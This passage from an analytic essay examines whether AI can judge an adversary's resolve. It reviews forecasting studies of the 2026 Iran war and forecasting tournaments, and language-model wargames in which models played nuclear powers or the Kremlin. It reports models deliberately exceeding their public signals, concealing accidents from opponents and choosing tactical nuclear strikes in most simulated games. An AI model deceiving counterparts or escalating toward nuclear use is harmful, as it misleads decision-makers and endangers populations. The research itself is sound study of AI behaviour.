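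CSET, the Georgetown centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, says leaders face a dilemma because they want AI to reduce their uncertainty about an adversary's intentions, but a system that is insecure, badly trained or applied to the wrong problem can misinform their decisions. Discovering that someone has compromised the system would create new uncertainty at the worst moment. Joel Brenner objects in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* that the data needed to avoid surprise are often missing or corrupted. Sticher's essay discusses where things are heading but does not test a system, so it can't settle the matter. Its forecast looks most likely to come true for questions such as whether Corvia has begun loading mines, and least likely for how long Corvia would hold out.

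### Software that learns an opponent's preferences

A more direct approach is to infer what an opponent wants from what it does. *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Deterrence*, a preprint, proposes to study this with the Mutual Deterrence Game, in which players decide whether to challenge each other and how to respond. The game is meant to test two theories that make conflicting predictions. Classical deterrence theory attributes the nuclear stand-off to the horror of mutual destruction. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* points out that this explanation requires players to be rational when deterred but irrational when they threaten a mutual destruction they would not rationally choose. Perfect deterrence theory tries to remove the contradiction by analysing related games under the same assumptions about preferences.

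The preprint's main result so far comes from a simulation in which a program played the game repeatedly and learned its adversary's preferences by trial and error. These included an aversion to unequal outcomes, to gains by the challenger and to losses by the defender. Such preferences matter for judging resolve because two opponents may make the same opening move for different reasons and then act differently as losses mount. A Corvia that mainly wants to avoid losing ships should give way sooner than one that mainly wants to keep the island from gaining.

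The experiments with people are still a proposal, and people are harder to read than simulated players. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu and Peterson (2025) analysed more than 90,000 decisions that people made in over 2,400 simple two-player games. They trained a neural network to predict the choices, then measured how much of its improvement over random guessing other models could achieve. The standard theory, in which each player chooses the best reply to the other's best reply, achieved only 22 per cent. A model of people who think one step ahead, make some mistakes and dislike risk achieved 82 per cent. A tool that assumes Corvia calculates perfectly would therefore rely on a poor description of how people play, at least when they first encounter a simple game. It is unknown whether cabinets with staffs and weeks to think behave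 the same way.

Learning what an opponent does is also not enough to profit from it. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008), people played repeatedly against learning programs. The programs detected exploitable play more sensitively than humans did, but responded too weakly to earn more from it.

A repeated game also gives the software many rounds with an opponent whose preferences stay the same, while the strait crisis may offer only one round. The allied staff could treat Corvia's reactions to past patrols and sanctions as further rounds, but those involved lower stakes and sometimes different leaders. Wright (2025), in *Who will we—and they—be on Day 30 or Day 1000 in deterrence?*, a report for an American defence planning office, adds that people are notoriously bad at anticipating their own future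 decisions, and that each side keeps changing in response to the other. The Corvian president may sincerely expect to hold out for a year but give up in the second month. In that case, software that had learned the president's preferences perfectly on the first day would be wrong by Day 60.

The preprint proposes that people and machines learn together, updating their beliefs about the adversary as the game goes on. It opposes letting the program decide alone, citing in part a bias towards escalation in autonomous AI. The planned experiments could show whether joint learning works, because a researcher can set the players' payoffs in advance and then check the software's inferences against them. With Corvia, the staff could check the software's inferences only against the next move.

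## How well AI reads a crisis as it unfolds

The staff would have more reason to trust a model's opinion about Corvia if the model had assessed other crises accurately. The obvious test is to give it the evidence officials had before a past war and compare its estimate with what happened, but its training data may include the outcome. Asked whether Kyiv will fall within 72 hours of a Russian invasion, any current model will answer no. That answer looks better than General Milley's reported warning that it could, but the model was trained on years of text written after Kyiv held.

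### Why past wars make poor tests

A model tested on a past war may already have learned the outcome from its training data, a problem researchers call training-data leakage. Deleting copies of the test questions from the training text doesn't solve it, because the outcome also appears in memoirs, translations and passing remarks. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research showing that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome is also unreliable. Hindsight can also affect which evidence looks important. People remember the reported blood supplies near Ukraine's border because an invasion followed. Similar reports before a crisis that ended without war would have attracted far less notice.

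A fair test uses events from after the model's training. Developers' cut-off dates are only approximate, and later rounds of training can add newer facts, so the safest method is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcome. That is slow, and researchers can't control whether a war begins. Li and colleagues used the next best option, a war that broke out after the models they tested were trained, and gave the models only the news published before each moment they asked about.

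### Eleven moments in the war with Iran

The study covers 27 February 2026, the day before American and Israeli strikes on Iran began, to 6 March, when Iran apologised to neighbouring countries. The researchers chose 11 moments from this period after reviewing the coverage and asking five people in the Middle East which events had struck them most. For each moment, they gathered reports that 12 international outlets had published between 1 February and that point. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787. They removed articles with duplicate titles but kept different outlets' reports of the same event, even conflicting ones, because a working analyst would face them too. When the text grew too long, they dropped the oldest articles.

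Five models read the same news: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a small version of Google's Gemini 3.1, and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model answered 42 checkable questions once, giving an analysis and a probability for each. The score for an answer is 1 minus the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A model that gives an event 80 per cent scores 0.80 if it happens and 0.20 if it doesn't. Answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.50.

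| Theme (number of questions) | Kimi | Qwen | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Gemini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war (13) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Spread to new countries and targets (13) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Economic shocks (9) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Political signalling (7) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
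| All questions (42) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

An average of 0.72 is well above guessing, but it is harder to say whether that is good because no human analysts answered the same questions.

The ranking of the models means less than it appears to because the scoring method rewards exaggeration. Suppose a model estimates that an event is 70 per cent likely, and such events happen 70 per cent of the time. If it reports 70 per cent, its average score will be 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.58. If it reports 100 per cent, its average score will be 0.70. GPT-5.4 came last, but it also tended to give the most cautious numbers, and Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a league table. The Brier score removes the incentive to exaggerate by squaring the errors, which gives the 70 per cent forecast an average squared error of 0.21 and the 100 per cent forecast 0.30.

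### The eve of the strikes

On 27 February the United States had two carrier groups and a very large air force within reach of Iran. Its negotiators had also been meeting Iran's in Geneva, where Omani mediators reported significant progress. The researchers asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory. Separately, they asked whether it could put sanctions or diplomatic pressure ahead of military action. The published scores imply these probabilities:

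| Model | Strikes on Iran | Sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi | 85% | 41% |
| Qwen | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini | 75% | 65% |

All five models took the build-up seriously, and the strikes began the next day. They disagreed about how far to believe the reports from Geneva. GPT-5.4 took them as a sign that Washington had not given up on diplomacy and that Trump could still step back. It wrote that he seemed to want "leverage, not necessarily war for its own sake". Claude argued that a force of that size creates pressure to use it, because bringing it home without large concessions would destroy Trump's credibility. It called the build-up "a trap of Trump's own making", which in Fearon's terms means that the deployment had tied Trump's hands.

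Claude read this case better, but the same argument would fail whenever a government masses its forces, gets the deal it wants and sends them home. The study includes no such crisis, so it can't show how often these models would raise a false alarm. A model that predicted war every time troops gathered would have done very well on 27 February. The models were also judging the intent of Washington, whose internal arguments are widely reported in the English-language press. They would have much less such reporting to draw on for Beijing.

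Each model's two probabilities add up to well over 100 per cent, a problem a staff could have spotted before knowing the outcome. The wording partly explains this, since "could" can be read as asking what is possible, and a government can negotiate one day and bomb the next. But when the researchers also asked how the dispute was most likely to be resolved, all the models predicted a fairly quick diplomatic settlement, with the build-up serving as pressure. An officer who asked only that question would have received a much calmer picture than one who asked about strikes. It would make sense to ask both questions and have the model reconcile its answers.

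### Economic effects and political choices

The models did best on the economic consequences of the war. When Qatar stopped producing gas on 2 March, they predicted that prices would rise, buyers in Europe and Asia would bid against each other, and importers would seek other suppliers. Claude identified that insurers could in effect close the Strait of Hormuz by cancelling cover, even if Iran never physically blocked it. Li and colleagues attribute the better scores to chains of cause and effect that a model can follow. Thousands of traders respond to a shortage in much the same way, and predicting their behaviour doesn't require knowing what any one person is thinking.

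A decision by a few leaders is harder to predict. After strikes damaged the Natanz nuclear site, the models put the probability that Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments at 66 to 95 per cent. Iran had not withdrawn when the study closed. Gemini also estimated a 65 per cent chance that Britain would join the war directly, giving weight to opposition politicians such as Nigel Farage, who were demanding it but were not the ones making the decision. Claude estimated 18 per cent, citing Britain's absence from the first strikes and its lack of warships in the Gulf.

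The models' answers diverged most where the political evidence was ambiguous. By 6 March Iran had apologised to its neighbours, and its intelligence service was rumoured to have contacted the CIA about a ceasefire. Kimi and Gemini were 55 percentage points apart on whether Iran might start pursuing talks. Two staffs reading the same newspapers would have briefed their ministers quite differently if one had used Kimi and the other Gemini.

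Some of the gap between the themes probably comes from the choice of questions. Several economic questions were nearly settled when the researchers asked them, such as whether attacks on tankers could make oil prices volatile. The economic question with the worst average, 0.34, was whether international navies would escort merchant ships, which is a political decision. But the models averaged 0.86 on whether the United States and Israel would target Iran's new leadership. They seem to do well when strong pressures all favor one outcome, whether the subject is gas prices or a government's intent, and badly when a small group could reasonably choose either course.

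One result on resolve is encouraging. The five models averaged 0.79 on whether Iran would keep attacking tankers, even though Iran had a reason to leave shipping alone: it needs the Strait of Hormuz for its own oil exports. Qwen reasoned that Iran's leaders saw the war as a threat to their survival and would accept the damage to their exports. The models had to judge how much harm Iran would bear, though Iran had already begun the attacks when the researchers asked.

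With so few questions, a single answer can shift a theme's average. Leaving out the worst question in each theme raises the political signalling average from 0.67 to about 0.73, but narrows its gap with the economic theme only from 0.12 to about 0.10. All 42 questions also concern one war, in which events depend on one another, so if Iran had surrendered on the third day, many answers would have been wrong together.

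Another difficulty is that the questions had no dates. The researchers counted an event as having happened if it had occurred by the time they wrote their paper, dated 18 March, and allowed at least a week for each question. A model's answer about whether Iran would leave its nuclear commitments might therefore have covered the next year, but been marked on whether it left within about two weeks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a different window could change some of the results. The short window suits a strategist's questions about an adversary's next move better than questions about its endurance.

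Some later news also seems to have reached the models. Claude's answer for 28 February refers to Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's new supreme leader, although the study's timeline dates the succession to 3 March. It also cites reports of Iranian missile strikes on American bases, when the question was whether Iran would retaliate. One possible cause is that news sites updated their pages under the original date. The other four models' answers to that question show no sign of the later news, so the effect on the averages may be small. Anyone repeating the test should check the articles for later events rather than rely on their date stamps.

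### Contests with human forecasters

Unlike the Iran study, forecasting tournaments compare AI with people, though on a much wider range of subjects. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs one in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. The systems, known as bots, usually combine one or more language models with news searches. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It then combines each team's forecasts into one, taking the median for yes-or-no questions.

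*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the professionals' probability for the correct answer divided by the bots' probability for it. If the professionals gave the correct answer a probability of 80 per cent, a lead of 0.26 points means that the bots gave it about 79.8 per cent. A lead of 20 points, roughly what the professionals had in the second quarter of 2025, means that the bots gave it about 65.5 per cent.

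That lead had already shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026. The summer difference is so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least as much about 94 times in 100. Four of the ten professionals still each outscored every bot. A buyer's choice of bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) records that bots were first, fourth and fifth in the summer standings on 20 August 2026. AI systems had taken the top two places by September, and AFP's October 2026 article *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* covered the first win by an AI system. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one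 of the competing AI firms, compares such results to exhibition matches. Luck can decide first place over fifty questions, so the team comparison is better evidence of skill.

ForecastBench, a third contest, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Half its questions come from databases, including one that counts incidents of political violence, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One system, built by Cassi AI, had moved ahead on the market questions. In April, superforecasters still led on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t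 Measure (Yet)* (2026).

As of 11 August, the best AI system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Epoch AI explains that 100 on this scale is a perfect score and 50 is an uninformed guess. The score is 1 minus the square root of the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, expressed as a percentage, so the typical error was about 23 percentage points for the AI system and about 24 for the superforecasters.

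The human figure comes from predictions the superforecasters made in July 2024, so the organisers estimate how they would compare on newer questions by adjusting for difficulty. The organisers planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. It also objects that the questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike those its clients ask. The firm has an interest in the result, but both points are fair. The Metaculus comparison at least uses fresh human forecasts, because its professionals answer in the same season as the bots.

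The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. A staff's own language model may not perform that well. The leading systems search for fresh reports, break a question into parts and combine several forecasts, while the models in the Iran study each gave one answer based on a fixed set of news reports.

On market questions, ForecastBench also shows human and machine forecasters the market's estimate from ten days before the forecast is due, an advantage that a crisis staff may not have. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.93. The organisers' basic models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5, barely better than guessing, when they didn't. Those models were simpler than the leading systems, so the drop may be smaller for a system with good search tools. But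 while a public market might put a price on whether Corvia will start a blockade, it almost certainly would not price whether Corvia would keep it up for 30 days against escorts.

### Resolve that nobody observes

The staff most needs an answer to that last question, but it may never get one. If Corvia doesn't start a blockade, or the allies don't send escorts, nobody will learn whether Corvia would have held out. A forecasting tournament would cancel the question and score no one. Forecasts of intent have a milder version of the same problem, as with the CIA's question about Syria's plans.

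The cases that do resolve are also unrepresentative, because governments choose which adversaries to test. Suppose the allied government faces 100 crises like this one. Its forecasting system puts the chance that the adversary would hold out at 20 per cent in 40 of them and at 80 per cent in the other 60. The government presses its demands only in the 40 that look safe. Eight of those adversaries hold out, which matches the forecast, so the system's record looks perfect. The adversaries in the other 60 crises might all have been bluffing, but the government never finds out because it backed down.

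A government will tend to discover and correct a system's underestimates of resolve, because it will press too hard and meet unexpected resistance. If the system overestimates resolve, the government can make unnecessary concessions for years without discovering the error. By the same logic, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object to studying only crises, since states with a reputation for firmness attract fewer challenges.

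Even a real test of resolve can be hard to read. Li and colleagues asked their models at each of the 11 moments how and when the conflict would end, but did not score the answers. Early on, Claude predicted two to eight weeks of intense fighting, followed by a ceasefire framework. By 6 March it expected a formal framework to take six to twelve weeks. By then the models expected shortages of American interceptor missiles and economic pain to force a pause. A government that stops because it has run out of missiles has reached the limits of its capability, but it may still be willing to fight.

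Forecasters can also do well in tournaments largely by expecting most things to stay as they are. Metaculus reminds its own bots, in their instructions, that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo". This is sound advice for many varied questions, but a crisis staff cares most about the rare week when the status quo changes.

Tournament skill may still help the staff judge resolve if they apply it to smaller questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether Corvia will keep its tankers on the long detour for another month, extend its reservists' service beyond 60 days, or start rationing fuel. Corvia is more likely to do these things if it is resolute than if it is bluffing, though it could do some of them for show. The staff can score the machine's forecasts on such questions every few weeks and compare them with its own. If the machine does well, the staff has good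 reason to trust its forecasts of what Corvia will do next month. To judge how much Corvia would bear, the staff still has to estimate how likely a bluffing government would be to ration fuel, and no tournament has scored anyone on that.

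## Using AI to play the adversary

A wargame can substitute for the test of Corvia's resolve that the real crisis may never provide. Someone plays Corvia, the staff make their own moves, and everyone sees who gives way. Country specialists usually play the adversary, but they are few and their time is expensive. An AI can play for as long as the staff want, but they still have to work out whether its moves resemble what the real Corvia would do.

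### Building the opponent

A language model needs written instructions before it can play a government, and what the designers write determines much of the outcome. The instructions first assign the model a role. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) invented two nuclear powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The instructions describe President Alpha as cautious, intellectual and afraid of looking weak, and Premier Beta as cunning, dramatic and ready to take risks. Each player also receives an intelligence assessment of the other leader. A scenario then sets the players' aims. In one scenario, the two states compete for rare-earth deposits, and whoever holds more territory after 15 turns gets all the deposits.

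Some designers use weights to represent disagreement within a government. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which a model played Russia. In its instructions, each of several Russian institutions had a weight, with the largest for Putin's regime, and the model had to combine them into one national decision. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by 0.1 if the diplomatic backlash grew. A separate penalty discouraged moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home.

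A staff simulating Corvia this way would have to decide how much weight to give the navy relative to the exporters who are losing money. That decision is already an estimate of Corvia's resolve, and it will strongly affect how long the simulated Corvia holds out.

The model also starts each turn with no memory of the last one unless the software supplies it. Payne's program showed each player what its opponent had announced and done over the previous five turns. If the opponent took nuclear action far beyond what it had announced, the program kept that record for longer, reducing its weight by about 15 per cent a turn, because people remember a betrayal longer than a routine move.

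The game's designers can give the model a menu of moves or let it write its own. A menu makes games easy to count and compare, but the model can't make a move that nobody thought to include. If the model writes its own moves, somebody has to judge what each one achieves.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne's players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model assessed the crisis and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then issued a public signal and chose a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

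The forecasts are what make the study useful here. Each one is a judgement of an opponent's intent, and the opponent's move shows at once how good it was. Payne scored the forecasts on a ladder of 30 moves, each with a number that the models did not see. These are some of the rungs:

| Value | Move |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
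| 3 | Formal protest |
| 50 | Border incursions and reconnaissance flights |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 250 | Nuclear test or remote detonation as a demonstration |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threat to destroy major cities |
| 950 | Final warning before a strategic strike |
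| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and other cities |

The next table shows how far the forecasts missed. A positive bias means that opponents acted more aggressively than the model expected.

| Model | Average error | Average bias | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

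Payne's main text reports the average errors as results from games without a deadline, but the appendix gives the same figures for all 21 games.

The ladder's rungs are unevenly spaced, so the same error in points can mean a small or large difference in escalation. GPT-5.2's average error of 97 points equals the distance from a formal protest to all-out conventional war, but near the top of the ladder it is less than the distance from threatening cities to issuing a final warning. Even a forecast within 50 points can be badly wrong, since recalling an ambassador (10) and sending troops across the border (50) are 40 points apart.

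Some forecasts also missed by much more than the averages suggest. Two-thirds of Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points, so the remaining third must have missed by about 150 points or more on average to produce an overall error of 85. A miss that large could mean expecting all-out conventional war and seeing a nuclear detonation. It is hard to judge how much insight the better forecasts required without comparing them with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move.

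GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate aggression, and its reading of Claude suggests one reason. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels, it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its moves. GPT-5.2 could see Claude's recent record but attributed the gaps to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude had trouble controlling itself. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 was usually careful to match its own actions to its words and did not consider that an opponent might exceed its signals on purpose.

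### When restraint ended

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and nine had none. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. The median of its highest moves rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 when there was a deadline. Its opponents often failed to predict the change.

In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had threatened to use nuclear weapons but had not followed through. Claude concluded that "their resolve may be cracking" and forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won the game.

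Gemini forecast less escalation than occurred in two games. In one, it cited GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it threatened and forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which the simulation's rule for random accidents turned into a full strategic attack. In the other, Gemini noted that repeated false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, and another accident turned it into an attack.

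These failures bear directly on Press's argument that present interests and power count for more in a crisis than a state's record. Claude and Gemini had good evidence that GPT-5.2 had been restrained, but they gave too little weight to the fact that, by the last turns, restraint meant certain defeat. A staff could make the same error if Corvia had twice backed down over fishing rights but its president would now lose office for abandoning a blockade.

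However, the game exaggerates the effect. The side that made the higher move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. A losing player therefore had nothing left to protect, while a real president who had lost a province would still have cities to protect. Some of the instructions also pushed players towards nuclear weapons. In one scenario, players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready.

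The finding that attracted the headlines was tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. That count covers every move from 450 upwards, so it may include games in which a player only threatened cities. No model chose any of the eight concessions, but the scoring gave them little reason to. The misreading of restraint seems more useful to a strategist than the number of simulated nuclear strikes, though 21 games are too few to show how common such misreading is.

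The models also misread each other's intent after accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that had the accident knew its move was unintended, and no model ever told its opponent. Payne found that opponents took accidents as deliberate aggression and blamed the other leader's character. One of the hypotheses about Corvia was that a regional commander might be exceeding orders, and an AI playing an ally or adversary may overlook that kind of explanation.

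### ChatGPT as the Kremlin

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University brought together fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries for Wolfe's game. An off-the-shelf model, which Wolfe identifies as ChatGPT 4.0, played Russia against them for five turns. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort, and the players had to decide what it was doing there and how to respond. Afterwards the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia assessed how realistically the model had played.

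They found it coherent. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the simulated Russia sent armed coast guard vessels to block the inspection and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged footage that presented the inspection as aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. In response, the attachés split between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the argument in public. Several reviewers recognised the mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable action from Russia's real conduct.

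The main criticism was that the model's Russia was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, never acted disproportionately and never tried to settle matters by a call between leaders. One specialist described Russian escalation as a repeated game of chicken, but the model rarely behaved that way. Wolfe traces the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to training on a broad range of text, which favours measured, consensus answers. The instructions gave Putin's regime the most weight but did not describe his tolerance of risk or what might provoke him. They also left out the GRU (Russian military intelligence) and the corruption, delays and bad information that hamper real Russian operations.

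A simulated adversary that is too rational would mislead a strategist when an accurate judgment matters most. A simulated Kremlin that weighed costs that carefully would probably have supported French intelligence's view that Putin would not try to conquer Ukraine.

The attachés also struggled to tell what the simulated Russia was trying to achieve. Its moves were consistent from turn to turn, but some, such as a proposal for a UN conference on the Arctic environment, seemed to serve no larger purpose. It gave short rationales that described what a move would accomplish but not why it had rejected the alternatives. The simulated Russia may have had no aim at all, whereas the real Kremlin would have one that evidence might reveal, even though it would not explain itself to NATO either. Wolfe recommends setting an objective at the start and showing it to the organisers, so that they can check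 afterwards whether the moves served it.

Factual errors made the problem worse. The model offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Poland does not buy. It also cited a 1974 maritime safety convention as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, until Latvia's attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zone. A real government might make a false legal claim on purpose, so the players could not know whether they faced a bluff or a software error.

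Wolfe accepts that such an adversary is inherently difficult to validate. The reviewers could report only whether its play looked Russian to them, and experts with a mistaken picture of Moscow will approve of a model that reproduces the same mistake.

### Models beside human players

A more direct test is to give people and models the same crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), an early study, compared models with national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Aggressiveness varied between models, and also depended on whether the researchers asked a model to write out the team's discussion or only to state the team's moves. The models also failed to reproduce the effects of the players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

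That last weakness should worry anyone who writes a detailed profile of a foreign leader and expects the model to follow it. Payne had each model play both Alpha and Beta, and found that it kept its characteristic behaviour in both roles. Payne offers this as evidence that the Cold War setting did not dictate the results. It also suggests that Claude, when playing Premier Beta, may
 behave more like itself than like the leader it was asked to play.

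*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes an earlier game that George Mason ran in December 2023. GPT-4 played a committee of senior American officials during a crisis over Taiwan, while a human committee handled the same crisis separately. GPT-4 was more cautious, relying on diplomacy and limited sanctions. The human committee escorted merchant ships through the strait and imposed sanctions on whole sectors of the Chinese economy. The players representing China backed down when they faced the human committee, but when they faced GPT-4 they seized two Taiwanese islands and prepared to invade.

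Jaffer and Jones think GPT-4's caution encouraged the attack. If so, the human players inferred weak resolve from restraint, as Claude and Gemini later did in Payne's games. But this was a single game without a control, and the people playing China were American institute staff who had heard some of the human committee's discussions.

Newer models don't match people much better. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that American MBA students had used in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

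Agreement between the models and the students was lowest in an exercise about Greenland and the Arctic and highest in one about a wildfire. The models' explanations focused on stability and cooperation and contained little reasoning about what an opponent might do. The comparison was with students rather than foreign leaders, and another class might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did. The result still suggests that a model's opening move may look more human than its later moves. This is a problem for judging resolve, which shows in how a government behaves after it begins to suffer losses.

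### Evidence about models or about people

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating games between models as wargames. They argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure. The players bring professional knowledge, habits and attitudes to risk that they may never have put into words, and the discussion afterwards brings out why they acted as they did. Games between models produce data on models, which reveal little about how people would manage a nuclear crisis.

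They also suggest that training data explains the escalation in such games. The classic books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and commitments, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely appear in the training data. If this is right, a model that has learned about Corvia mainly from the Corvian government's own statements may overestimate that government's resolve, because it has good reason to look tougher than it is.

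League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer a different explanation, based on their own games in which AI played two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they found ways to step back from the crisis, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways to step back, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

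League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models' disposition. They acknowledge that a few runs of each version are too few to be sure. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so either the goals or the format might explain the results. Goals and disposition could also both contribute, since a model could learn coercive strategies from its training text and use them only when its instructions tell it to win. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model, varying the goals and the format separately.

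Whichever explanation proves right, the follow-up games show why a simulation can't discover an adversary's intent. One line about Red's objective made the difference between a settlement and nuclear war, and the staff don't know Corvia's objective. If they write that Corvia is determined to control the strait, the simulated Corvia will act that way whether or not the real one would.

League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal much more about models than about how people would fight. They defend the games because governments will increasingly take advice from AI, which makes its behaviour worth studying. That is a good reason to use the games to study AI advice, but not to judge an adversary's intent. If the allied staff learned which model Corvia's planners consult, they could use it to find out what advice those planners are probably getting, but they still wouldn't know whether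 Corvia's president follows it.

The objection also applies in part to human players. In the Taiwan game, Americans played China, so their moves were evidence of how Americans imagine China. Human players do share some things with foreign leaders that a model lacks, such as fear, fatigue and a life after the crisis, and an expert can say which past experience prompted a move. Panda and Reddie are right about the main point, and a Corvia played by humans would also need support from outside evidence.

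Models may also repeat history when they should be responding to the game. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing a real country might similarly repeat what that country did in its last crisis.

### Small changes, different answers

Two studies from August and September 2026 measured how easily a model's choices change. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 151 situations, 76 of them crises that might escalate. In those crises, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order.

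All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A staff that plays a crisis once therefore sees only one of several outcomes the model might have produced. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

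The name of the country also affected the models' recommendations. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in doctrine, since in a smaller check a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. It may also reflect stereotypes. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and do not say which recommendations were right.

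Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, which seems hard to reconcile with nuclear use in 95 per cent of Payne's games. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the difference arises because Payne's figure counts games rather than individual choices. The games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices across both players. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap presumably comes from Payne's scoring, scenarios and models. Anyone who quotes such a figure should say whether it is a percentage of games or of choices.

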